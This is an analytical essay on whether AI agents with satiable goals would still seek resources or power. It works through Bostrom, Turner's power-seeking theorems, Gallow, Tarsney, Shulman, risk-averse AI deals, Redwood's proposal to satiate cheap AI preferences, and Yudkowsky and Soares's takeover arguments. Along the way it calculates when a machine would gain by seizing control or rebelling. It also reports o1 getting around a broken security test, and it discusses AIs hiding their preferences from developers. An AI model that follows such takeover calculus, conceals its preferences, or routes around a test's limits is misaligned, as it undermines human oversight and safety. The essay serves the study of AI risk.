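The capped agent is indifferent to the garden's energy partly because it knows exactly what each action will do. If a flip sometimes failed, two units of energy might not be enough to get two ones, and the agent could use spare energy.

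## Why an agent with a satiable goal might still gather resources

An agent whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips has a satiation point, because it rates no outcome higher than having made that many. But it can't be completely sure it has succeeded. Its counter may have skipped a clip, or a few clips may not meet the specification. If success has a utility of 1 and anything else has a utility of 0, the agent's expected utility is its probability of success, and a resourceful agent can nearly always find a way to raise that probability slightly.

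This argument doesn't need non-satiation over outcomes. Neither does a second one, which starts from the observation that resources give an agent more options.

### Thirty-two paperclips

Bostrom made the argument from uncertainty in 2012, in a footnote about a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and to correct any mistakes. It could then run more batches of tests, each less useful than the last. Bostrom concluded that the machine would keep testing, and keep acquiring resources for the tests, as long as there was "no relevant cost" and no other action had a higher expected utility.

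In another footnote, Bostrom points out that information has no value to an agent if it will never affect a decision. So recounting the paperclips is useful only if the machine could do something about a wrong count.

Suppose the machine has made its million paperclips and there is a 1% chance that the number is wrong. Each recount uses one unit of resources and has an even chance of catching an error, which the machine then fixes. Every recount therefore halves the probability of failure, and after *n* recounts the probability of success is

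v(n) = 1 − 0.01/2ⁿ

The first recount adds 0.005 to the probability of success, the second adds 0.0025, and the *n*th adds 0.01/2ⁿ. If each unit lowers the machine's utility by one millionth of full utility, the thirteenth is just worth having because it adds about 1.2 millionths. The fourteenth would add only 0.6 millionths, so the machine stops at 13. The next table repeats the calculation for other reductions in utility per unit.

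| Cost of each unit, as a share of full utility | Units the machine acquires | Remaining chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 0 | 1 in 100 |
| One thousandth | 3 | 1 in 800 |
| One millionth | 13 | about 1.2 in a million |
| One billionth | 23 | about 1.2 in a billion |
| One trillionth | 33 | about 1.2 in a trillion |
| Zero | No limit | Approaches zero |

Suppose each extra unit brings the machine half the benefit of the one before. Ten halvings divide the benefit by about a thousand, so making units a thousand times cheaper leads the machine to acquire only about ten more. It keeps acquiring them indefinitely only if they are free.

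In consumer theory, v stops rising once an agent can afford its satiation point. Here the satiation point is certain success, which the machine cannot reach with any finite number of recounts. So v keeps rising toward a ceiling without reaching it, like the utility function 1 − e^(−x/10) discussed earlier. The strong version of premise 3, that more resources are always better, can therefore be true of a machine with a satiable goal.

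An agent with a satiable goal might keep gathering resources to make success more certain, but this makes sense only if each extra unit improves its chances. Suppose a machine has to make a fixed number of paperclips and checks the total with a counter that always mistakes two tangled clips for one. Recounting with the same counter will repeat the mistake, so the machine would need a different kind of test, such as weighing the clips. A very capable machine could probably always think of another way to have gone wrong, including a fault in its own memory, and give it some tiny probability, but a simple factory controller with one counter could not.

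### What counts as a cost

If a machine cares only about paperclips, an hour of work lowers its expected utility only if the work lowers its probability of success. For some goals, this makes the argument from uncertainty stronger than the table suggests.

Suppose the machine's goal is to *have made* 32 paperclips, so that nothing can undo its success once it has made them. It has finished, but estimates a one-in-a-million chance that some clip is faulty. It can stop or build an enormous inspection plant. There is a 10% chance that the plant will explode and destroy the machine before it can fix a fault. Otherwise, the plant is certain to find and fix any fault.

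If the clips are fine, the machine has already succeeded, so the explosion does no harm by its standards. If a clip is faulty, stopping means certain failure, while building the plant gives a 90% chance of success. Stopping therefore has an expected utility of 0.999999, and building the plant has one of 0.9999999. Because the choice makes a difference only if the machine has failed, it builds the plant however small the chance of a fault, just as it would if it knew that it had failed.

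The result changes if the clips must still exist in a year and an explosion would destroy them too. Building the plant then has an expected utility of 0.9, so the machine stops. A goal of *exactly* 32 clips can also encourage caution, because a botched repair might leave the machine with 33. Whether resources are "nearly free" for a satiable agent depends partly on whether it can still lose what it has achieved.

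A designer could also make the utility function itself penalize resource use, for instance by subtracting one millionth for every unit the machine uses. The machine would then stop after 13 recounts, even if better technology made energy and computers far more plentiful. But its utility would no longer depend only on paperclips.

### Will resources become nearly free?

Bostrom gives a broader version of the argument in the main text of his 2012 paper. He calls it "entirely unwarranted" to suggest that a superintelligence with no rivals would be content with modest resources, such as enough computers to run its own mind. With mature technology, it could use matter and energy for almost any purpose, including backup systems and defenses. Even a machine that cared only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to guard the planet and to work out better ways to arrange things there.

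Bostrom also expects the cost of resources from space to "decline radically" because of von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from whatever material they find. A machine would need to build only one successful probe, whose descendants could gradually colonize much of the observable universe. Bostrom argues that expansion could then be worthwhile even if the extra resources were only slightly useful. He thinks it might continue indefinitely despite steeply declining returns.

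Whether the machine would continue depends on how fast the cost falls compared with the benefit. In the paperclip example, the benefit halves with each unit. If the first unit costs one millionth of full utility and each later unit costs 10% less than the one before, the machine stops after 15 units instead of 13. If each later unit costs 60% less, the cost shrinks faster than the benefit and the machine never stops. A radical fall in costs therefore does not create unlimited demand unless the cost keeps falling fast enough.

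To the related objection that a machine which gives less weight to the future would eventually stop launching probes, Bostrom replies that discounting reduces the value of the resources a future probe uses by the same factor as the value of those it will bring. This is correct, but it doesn't help with satiable goals. The twentieth recount is worth little because the machine has already done nineteen, and the success of those nineteen doesn't reduce the resources the next one takes.

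Even if launching a probe carries only a one-time risk, that risk also has to be small enough to justify the launch. After 13 recounts, the paperclip machine's chance of failure is about 1.2 in a million, so all the resources in the universe could raise its expected utility by no more than that. If the launch has even a one-in-100,000 chance of making the machine fail, the machine should not launch the probe. A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible could gain galaxies' worth of them from the same probe, and might reasonably accept a much larger risk.

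Bostrom recognizes other exceptions. Gathering more resources may not be worthwhile for a machine that has no easy way to collect them or turn them into something useful, or for one with equally powerful competitors. If a machine arrives late, others may already have taken everything within its reach.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow raises a more basic objection in *Instrumental Divergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024). He had heard people argue in conversation that a superintelligence would acquire resources because it could do so at little cost. He replied that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can know that a machine's costs will be low without knowing something about its desires. One of his examples is a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stockpiling resources would delay the milk, even if it were easy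 to do.

The milk example shows that a satiable goal can include its own reason to stop, in this case the demand for speed. Gallow's objection works well against confident claims about machines with unknown goals, but it is weaker against Bostrom's footnote, which specifies the goal. If we know that a machine cares only about having made 32 paperclips, we know that it won't mind the effort.

### Counting options

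The second argument is meant for cases where we don't know what a machine wants. Resources let the machine do more things, so it is more likely to be able to do something it likes.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) presents the first formal theory of this idea. The 2021 conference version contains the theorem about shuffled rewards that Thorstad criticizes. The agent in the theory moves through a finite network of states and receives a reward in each. It follows an *optimal policy*, a rule for choosing moves that earns the highest total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less.

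They define the *power* of a state as roughly the best average reward the agent could earn from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. The definition leaves out the reward for the starting state because the agent can't affect it.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down can only stay shut down, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random reward. An agent that can stay where it is, or move to a second state and stay there, has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards. If it can visit the second state only on every other step, its power is between 1/2 and 2/3.

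To compare larger networks, Turner and colleagues ask whether one set of options contains a copy of another. A room with three exits contains a copy of a room with two, even if the exits lead to different places. They prove two main results, which Thorstad restates in simplified form:

- If the options in one state contain a copy of the options in another, then at least as many shufflings of the rewards make the first state more powerful as make the second more powerful.
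- If two moves lead to separate parts of the network, and the first part contains a copy of the second, then the first move tends to be optimal at least as often.

In the smallest interesting case, choice A leads to one end state, and choice B lets the agent pick between two others. If the agent's values for the three states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, no two are equal, and each state is equally likely to be the best. B is therefore the better choice in two cases out of three. If B let the agent pick among a million end states, A would be better only about once in a million times.

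### Agents that are easy to please

These figures depend on no two states being equally good. For a satiable agent, many states may be equally good, since all of them satisfy it completely. Suppose instead that each end state is satisfactory with probability 0.9 and otherwise unsatisfactory, and that the agent knows which states are satisfactory.

| What the agent finds | Probability | Preference |
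|---|---|---|
| A's state is satisfactory and neither of B's is | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.9% | A |
| A's state is unsatisfactory and at least one of B's is satisfactory | 0.1 × 0.99 = 9.9% | B |
| Anything else | 89.2% | Indifferent |

The agent is still more likely to prefer B than A, but it usually has no preference. If it chose at random whenever it was indifferent, it would pick B 54.5% of the time, down from 66.7%.

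Turner and colleagues' theorem still holds here. They count a move as optimal even if another is equally good, so B is optimal in 99.1% of cases and A in 90.1%. In about nine cases out of ten, the agent wouldn't go to any trouble to get B, because A is at least as good. Someone who read only that B is optimal more often might expect otherwise.

Even if B led to a million options, at most 10% of agents would have a reason to choose it, because the single state A leads to already satisfies the other 90%.

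A satiable goal can still be hard to achieve. If each state has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being satisfactory, and B offers 10,000 states, about 99.9% of agents prefer B. An agent searching for a cure for a disease, for example, might need only one effective drug but still want many candidates to test.

Uncertainty also makes options more valuable. If the agent in the table had to choose between A and B before learning which states were satisfactory, B would give it a 99% chance of success and A only 90%, so every such agent would prefer B. The second state behind B would serve as a backup, as spare parts might for the paperclip machine.

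### From options to resources

Turner and colleagues' theorems concern options and apply most clearly to shutdown. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal policies for very patient agents tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents in the environment. Thorstad objects that they don't argue for this conjecture at any length, and he looks for an argument that might support it.

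An agent with a satiable goal might still take as many resources as possible to widen its options and stop people from narrowing them. Thorstad replies that getting rid of people could also close off options, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with. Besides, an agent can value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe.

The fact that agents seek power doesn't by itself show that they will take much from others. In Turner and colleagues' sense, an agent gains power whenever it can expect to do better by its own goals. An agent that wants to save the whales seeks power in this sense, and so does one that wants to drink green tea, though it might need only a kettle. We can't tell how much either will take from others until we know what it would count as success.

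Thorstad also asks how much power an agent would seek. Most people want to be paid, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world. An argument that AI threatens humanity's existence has to show not just that machines would seek some power, but that many would seek enough to permanently disempower people if they succeeded. Thorstad calls this second claim *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of his paper, Thorstad (2024) adds that such theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the machines, whereas we want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make. A theorem about shuffled rewards shows at most that designers should use some judgment. He grants that choosing a good reward function may be difficult, but says that this claim needs its own argument.

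Thorstad's 2026 paper illustrates the point with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the numbers would give a possible set of values, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have held them. He thinks the same may be true of a machine that learns its values under reasonably good training. This is a fair reply to an argument that relies only on counting possible sets of values, but how reassuring it is depends on how well the training works, and designers can't always tell what a system has learned.

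Turner's view of the theorems changed, but he first strengthened them in Turner and Tadepalli (2022), *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. In a toy example, the earlier theorem showed that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the shuffled rewards. Turner and Tadepalli raised that minimum to three-quarters. They also extended the theory to agents that don't follow optimal policies, because trained systems may be far from optimal.

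In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an older online post about the research. ("MDPs" are Markov decision processes, the kind of network that the agent moves through.) Turner wrote that the post was correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of giving AI systems the goals we intend, because it gave an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training. The mathematics is sound, but Turner, its first author, no longer regarded it as a guide to how trained systems would behave.

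### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about, and asks what we could predict about its choices from its rationality alone. He represents Sia's desires by giving each possible world a random number. The numbers are independent of one another and have the same average for every world, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it.

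Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts in any single decision. For example, it is as likely to prefer seizing a power station as leaving it alone.

This seems to conflict with Tarsney's result that a random agent is more likely to choose a situation that offers all the options of another plus some extra ones. But Gallow and Tarsney count outcomes differently. Gallow's worlds include a record of what Sia chose, so winning ten games with a second computer and winning ten without one are different worlds, and Sia might prefer one to the other. In Tarsney's model, the two can be the same outcome, so an agent with more resources can still get everything it could get before.

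Tarsney's description is more accurate for a robot that cares only about winning ten games, because the robot doesn't care how many computers it uses. Gallow's assumptions nearly rule such a robot out. Under them, an exact tie between the expected utilities of two acts has probability zero, so Gallow's agent, Sia, always has some preference about the second computer, even when that computer doesn't affect the number of wins.

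Gallow found three ways in which even random desires make some choices more likely than others. One is a bias toward acts that leave less to chance. An act that leads to one world for certain has whatever value Sia gives that world, which may be very high or very low. An act that might lead to many worlds has an average of their values, which tends to be middling. If the values follow a bell curve and there are at least three acts to choose from, the act with the widest spread of possible values is the most likely to have the highest value. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probabilities of its possible outcomes, adding them, and taking the square root. The result is 1 for a certain outcome and about 0.71 for a coin toss.

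The bias is modest. In Gallow's example with three acts, the probabilities that Sia will choose each are 38%, 33% and 29%. The bias also doesn't clearly favor gathering resources. Gallow suggests that Sia might leave more to chance by improving its own mind, since it couldn't foresee what it would later decide.

The second bias is toward keeping the agent's current desires, which Bostrom also listed as an instrumental goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even this, arguing that giving up a goal is not a failure to take the means to it.

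The third bias is toward acts that allow more choices later. Suppose somebody offers Sia a different prize on each of five days, and it must take the fifth if it has refused the other four. If it is equally likely to want each prize most, it will turn down the first four times out of five. The arithmetic is the same as in the choice between A and B, with B leading to four end states.

An agent can have this third bias without protecting itself. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so if Sia commits to a plan at the outset, it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

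By the same reasoning, Sia is biased toward gathering resources only where resources lead to more choices. When Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, one reader objected that most random agents would value control over the future and so would gather power early. Gallow replied that the reader's example involved competing biases, and that he had no idea which would be stronger.

He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are not at all likely to say either.

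### When one position is more powerful than another

Tarsney responds to Gallow and Thorstad. Gallow wrote that if we define power as the ability to pursue one's ends without any downside, power is obviously valuable, but it is equally obvious that birthday candles with no downside are never a disadvantage. Tarsney accepts that some of his theorems are elementary but thinks they still have consequences. If a position improves an agent's options in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent among all outcomes will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

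He also answers the warning about "more likely" and "likely". He argues that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent machine would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

But Tarsney shows that counting options can mislead. Suppose that going up leads to outcomes X, Y and Z with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives the agent a choice between two gambles over the same outcomes, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The lower path has more options, and the first is a copy of the upper gamble with X and Y swapped. Yet a random agent is no more likely to go down than up. It goes up if it prefers X to Y and down if it prefers Y to X, and the extra gamble never changes that choice.

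More generally, he proves that no ranking by power that covers every pair of situations can predict what random agents tend to choose. His proof compares two kinds of influence over a set of outcomes. With four outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The other position lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. The table shows the chance of success for two kinds of agent.

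| What satisfies the agent | Rule one outcome out | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Any of three outcomes | 1 | 5/6 |
| Only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easily pleased agent prefers to rule out the one result it dislikes, while a hard-to-please agent prefers to promote the one result it wants. Neither option is more powerful in a sense that would let us predict which one an unknown agent would choose.

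Agents with satiable goals can need different resources. An agent whose goal is already met might use walls and spare parts to guard against the few things that could go wrong, while one that has not yet found what it needs might prefer laboratories. Real choices often involve such trade-offs, so the theory may not predict them until we know more about the agent's goal.

Tarsney thinks his results are most useful for predicting what machines would do if they had a good chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for any agent, and near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive. He expects the results to be of relatively little use in a world of many competing agents, where none could hope to get close to such power and trying would be dangerous.

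A machine with a satiable goal might not seek even absolute power if its prospects without it are, as Tarsney puts it, "already very desirable". Suppose the machine will succeed with probability *s* if it takes no further action. Absolute power would guarantee success, but trying to get it has a probability *p* of ruining the machine's chances entirely. Trying has an expected utility of 1 − *p*, so the machine tries only if *p* is smaller than 1 − *s*, its present chance of failure. With a 10% chance of success, it would accept any risk below 90%. If it were already 99.9999% likely to succeed, it would refuse any risk greater than one in a million.

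## How steeply the value of more resources falls

An agent can always want more resources and still be unwilling to risk much to get them. How much it will risk depends on how much better off they would make it, which can be very little.

### Always wanting more and risking a lot for it

Discussions of acquisitive machines often fail to distinguish three properties. An agent may be insatiable, meaning that it always prefers more resources. Its utility may be unbounded, meaning that it has no finite upper limit. It may also be willing to gamble most of what it has for a chance of more. An agent with unbounded utility cannot have a satiation point, but the properties are otherwise independent.

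Let *x* be an agent's share of all the resources that anyone could ever reach, and suppose that their value to the agent is

v(x) = 1 − e^(−1000x)

This function never stops rising, so the agent is never satiated. But 0.1% of all resources already gives it a value of 0.632, and 1% gives it 0.99995. The remaining 99% adds only about one part in 22,000.

Suppose the agent can either have 1% of all resources for certain or try to seize everything and end up with nothing if it fails. If the attempt succeeds with probability *p*, its expected utility is *p* × v(1), so the agent tries only if *p* is greater than v(0.01)/v(1). An agent that values every unit equally, with v(x) = x, tries whenever *p* is above 1%, while the agent with the curved function tries only when *p* is above 99.995%.

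| Value of a share x | Satiation point | Bounded | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | None | No | 1% |
| log₁₀(1 + 10¹⁰⁰x) | None | No | 98% |
| 1 − e^(−x) | None | Yes | 1.6% |
| 1 − e^(−1000x) | None | Yes | 99.995% |
| min(x, ½) | Half of everything | Yes | 2% |
| min(x, 1/100) | 1% of everything | Yes | Never tries |

A share cannot exceed 1, so the third column describes what would happen if the formula continued to larger and larger stocks.

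The agent that would be content with half of all resources has a satiable goal, yet it would risk its 1% for a 3% chance of seizing everything. The agent with logarithmic utility would refuse that gamble even with a 97% chance of success, although it always values having more. A satiable goal is therefore not very reassuring unless the machine would be satisfied with roughly what it already has or could get peacefully.

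### Why utility may need a ceiling

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, in the form given earlier, cover lotteries with a finite number of prizes and allow utility to rise without limit. Savage's axioms also cover gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that they imply that utility is bounded.

An old puzzle known as the St. Petersburg game shows where the trouble comes from. Suppose a chess robot values every win equally, without limit. Somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the robot gets 2 wins if that happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Its expected number of wins is

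½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. The robot must therefore prefer the game to ten certain wins, and it prefers ten wins to none. By the continuity axiom, some small enough chance of playing the game, with no wins otherwise, should be worse than ten certain wins.

But no chance is small enough. A shortened game that stops after 10,000,001 tosses, and pays nothing if no heads has appeared, has finitely many prizes and an expected value of 10,000,001 wins. A one-in-a-million chance of playing it is therefore worth slightly more than ten wins. The full game pays at least as much however the tosses fall, so a one-in-a-million chance of playing that must also beat ten certain wins. The same argument works for any smaller chance, with a later cut-off. An agent that ranks such games, and never thinks a gamble worse because a prize has improved, can therefore satisfy continuity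 only if its utility has a ceiling, which prevents the prizes from doubling in utility forever.

So Bales's chess player, who gains one unit of utility for every win with no limit, satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms but not Savage's, which require utility to be bounded. Requiring a bound does very little to make the player safer. If its utility for *n* wins were instead 1 − e^(−n/N), with N far larger than the number of games anyone could play before the stars burn out, its utility would be bounded, but it would rank gambles over achievable outcomes almost exactly as before. The theorem requires a ceiling, but the agent need never get close enough to it for further wins to lose much value. One can also reject the theorem's starting point and say that a rational agent need not rank infinite gambles that nobody will ever offer it.

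### When fighting is worth it

Omohundro's warnings fit best where a machine is strong enough to take what it wants. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010), Carl Shulman considered machines that might be able to overpower humanity but couldn't count on it. He argued that such machines are less threatening because they are less likely to win a conflict and have less motive to start one. Their motive depends on how the expected utility of cooperating compares with the utilities of successful and failed aggression.

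If C, S and F are the utilities of cooperation, success and failure, a machine attacks only if its chance of success is greater than

(C − F) / (S − F)

In the share-or-seize example, F is 0 and S is 1. To deter an agent that has a 20% chance of success, people must raise C to 0.2. If the agent values every unit equally, they must offer it a fifth of everything. If its value function v is 1 − e^(−1000x), v reaches 0.2 at a share of about 0.022%, so offering that much would be enough.

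Shulman therefore suggested two ways to reduce the risk if nobody can build a reliably safe AI. Developers could build systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy. They could also credibly commit to treating potentially threatening systems well enough that a successful attack would bring those systems little extra benefit. Later work has developed both ideas in much more detail.

### Paying a machine not to rebel

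In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI systems to treat resources as having diminishing marginal utility, whatever their final goals turn out to be. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If its goals went wrong in training, people could pay it to cooperate. Thornley also criticized Omohundro's mathematics of coherence.

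They recommend a utility function with the same shape as the one above:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars, and a larger α makes the curve flatten sooner. Suppose α is 0.01, a rebellion has an even chance of giving the AI unlimited wealth or leaving it with nothing, and the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. The rebellion is worth 0.5, since utility never exceeds 1. A promise of *w* dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01w)), which is greater than 0.5 once *w* reaches about $394. If the AI discounts the future at 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day has that total value. An AI that valued every dollar equally would need a promise of more than half the universe.

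An agent with this function takes the same gambles however rich it is. An extra $1,000 of background wealth multiplies every e^(−αw) in the calculation by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. Paying the AI therefore does not gradually make it more willing to take risks.

Too much caution causes a different problem, because an AI with a very large α would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. The $10 already gives it nearly everything it wants. With a much smaller α, such as one millionth, the AI is almost indifferent between $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001, so in everyday business it behaves much like an agent that values every dollar equally. Yet about $3.94 million would be enough to stop it from rebelling when rebellion has an even chance of success.

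These AIs always want more resources. Thornley and MacAskill say that it might be better to create AIs that don't care about acquiring resources, but they expect this to be very hard, partly because AIs will need to gather resources in many of their training tasks. They would therefore keep Omohundro's drive but change how steeply the value of more resources falls. They also concede that it seems unwise to prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. But an agent with that preference satisfies all four axioms, so the usual money pumps don't work on it and it has no obvious reason to change its preferences.

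To accept a deal, the AI must also think it is more likely to be paid than to win a rebellion. If it is 99% sure of winning, it will rebel unless it is more than 99% sure of being paid, however much money it is offered. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, and hope to make deals with weaker systems that could then help to align the stronger ones. For the same reason, if the AI thinks a foreign government is 50% likely to keep its promise, that government could offer it the universe and the AI would still prefer a $394 promise that it thinks is 51% likely to be kept. But a government that it thought was 52% likely to pay could win it over with about $327.

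In an online discussion of the proposal, one participant pointed out a drawback of risk-averse AIs. An AI that values every dollar equally may rebel even when its chances are poor, and catching it would give people much more compelling evidence of danger than a deal would. The participant still thought risk-averse AIs would be better on balance, perhaps with some of both kinds.

### Does caution carry over to large stakes?

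Nobody can safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so the proposal depends on whether caution learned from small gambles carries over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, including Thornley, tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026). They used several methods to make Qwen3-8B, a small language model, choose cautiously when little was at stake, then offered it gambles with astronomical stakes.

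Before training, the model chose the safe option, labelled "Cooperate", 2% of the time. Fine-tuning on examples of cautious choices raised this to around 70%, training on pairs of better and worse answers to 52%, and adjusting the model's internal activations while it ran to 39%. Some of the learned caution persisted across 98 orders of magnitude. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in larger and smaller models and in two other model families.

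That is a large change, but a system that doesn't cooperate three times in ten would be a poor safeguard. Zhang and colleagues say the method is not yet reliable. We also can't be sure from a small model's answers what a much more capable one would do if it recognized a real opportunity.

### Giving an AI the cheap things it wants

Some unintended goals may take few resources to satisfy to begin with. An AI that mainly wants a high score from the program that grades its work, for example, doesn't need much electricity. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (Redwood Research, 2026) suggests that developers grant such wishes as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control. For instance, they could give it the maximum score after every task and use that score to compute a training update that they never apply to the working model.

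Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to give everyone an honest way to get food. Similarly, an AI that can get its score honestly has less reason to cheat for it.

Suppose the payment gives the AI 99% of the utility it could get by seizing control, and the AI is 90% sure that developers will keep paying. If all its unintended preferences take few resources to satisfy, it should rebel only if its chance of success is above roughly 0.99 × 0.9, or 89%. Developers can raise that threshold by keeping their promises, which takes almost no resources.

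Finding out what an AI wants is harder. It might hide its preferences because it expects disapproval or doubts that the offer is real. A satisfied AI might also put less effort into its work, although Redwood Research thinks developers could test for this and perhaps train it away.

The main danger is that an AI may also have ambitious goals. If 90% of its motivation comes from wishes that take few resources to satisfy and the rest from a wish for power, then once the easy wishes are satisfied, the wish for power will determine most of its remaining decisions. The AI would still be much more careful than a purely ambitious one, because it would lose the payments if it were caught.

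### One open-ended goal among many

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think mixed motives of this kind defeat most hopes of satisfying an AI. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that people want only so much oxygen but may go on wanting to improve the world. As in the earlier example with twenty wants, a single preference that never satiates makes the whole set insatiable. They expect a machine with such a preference to want to devote all the universe's remaining resources to it.

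This is correct as a claim about satiation, but it leaves open how much the machine would risk for the extra resources. To find out, give a small weight to a goal that values every unit equally:

v(x) = 0.999 × (1 − e^(−1000x)) + 0.001 × x

Both parts run from 0 to 1, so the open-ended goal has one thousandth of the total weight. A guaranteed 1% of everything is now worth 0.99896, and everything is worth 1. The agent will try to seize everything only if its chance of success is above about 99.9%.

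| Weight on the open-ended goal | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| None | 99.995% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 90.1% |
| 50% | 50.5% |
| 100% | 1% |

A small open-ended goal barely changes what the agent does when seizing everything is dangerous, but it can change the agent's choice when success is almost certain. At a 99.95% chance of success, the agent without the extra goal takes its 1%, while the agent that gives the goal a 0.1% weight tries to seize the rest. If taking more has no risk or other downside, any positive weight is enough to make the agent do it.

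Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strong for the machine they have in mind, one so far ahead of people that it would face almost no danger. It is much weaker for the less powerful systems that Shulman and Thornley and MacAskill discuss. The weight a system gives each of its goals also matters a great deal, and nobody knows how to measure these weights in a trained system, let alone keep the weight of an unwanted goal below 1%.

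Yudkowsky gives another reason to expect AIs to seek more resources in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). If a company built an AI that escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another AI. Developers want systems that keep trying until they solve hard problems. As an early example, Yudkowsky cites OpenAI's o1 model, which was supposed to break into a computer during a security test. The target failed to start because of a fault in the test, so o1 found a way to start a new copy and make it output the secret text.

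The episode shows persistence in a task, but not a wish for more once the task is over. Thornley and MacAskill make the related point that a flattening utility curve describes which gambles an agent will accept, not how hard it will work for the next dollar. Hedge funds design bonuses so that employees who are cautious with their own money still make bold trades. If this also works for AI, a company could have a system that is both hard-working and cautious, though it would still need a reason to make the system cautious.

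### Would there be enough for everyone?

A machine that wants more resources might get them elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute to the physicist Frank Tipler the view that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a machine can take the Earth as well as the asteroids, even if solar panels are easier to run in space. They estimate that the living matter on an average square meter of land holds around 100 million joules of chemical energy, which a machine could use in addition to the Earth's sunlight. They compare this to people cutting down chimpanzees' forests, even though people have plenty of land elsewhere and many of them like chimpanzees.

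Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence might surround the Sun with solar collectors, and that leaving a gap for the Earth would mean giving up only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, for $77 of a $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford it, but that alone doesn't give him a reason to pay.

This reply succeeds against the argument from abundance alone. A machine that always wants more, cares nothing for people and could close the gap without sacrifice or risk would do slightly better by closing it. But the loss from leaving it open can be extremely small. Let *x* now be the machine's share of the Sun's light, and suppose the machine already controls all the light. If it values every unit equally, it loses about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its total utility by sparing the Earth. If such a goal has a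 weight of 0.1%, the loss is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹³. If the machine has only the function 1 − e^(−1000x), the loss is less than 10⁻⁴⁴⁰.

So a very slight reason to spare the Earth would be enough. If darkening it carried a one-in-a-billion risk of losing everything, even the machine that values every unit equally would leave the gap for sunlight. But sparing the Earth could also be risky. Yudkowsky and Soares note that surviving humans might build a rival superintelligence, and a machine that took this into account would have a reason to remove them unrelated to sunlight.

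The order in which a machine gains resources also matters, because a machine that has not yet left the Earth can use only the Earth's share of sunlight. With the function 1 − e^(−1000x), that share is worth about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ to a machine that has nothing, enormously more than it is worth to a machine that owns the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that even a machine content with a few solar systems would begin by digging up the planet it started on. "Cheaply satisfied" therefore has to mean satisfied by an amount that is small by human standards. A machine that would settle for 1% of the reachable universe could still use up the Earth and many times more before it got there.

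### Taxing people instead of robbing them

All these calculations treat people as obstacles, but the economist Henry Thompson treats them as producers. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), he imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own, for its paperclips. The machine is as acquisitive as Omohundro feared, but Thompson finds that it often does better by leaving people with something.

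In the simplest case, a government can punish theft. The machine trades instead of stealing if punishment would leave it worse off than trading would, and if people would lose less by punishing it than by leaving the theft unpunished.

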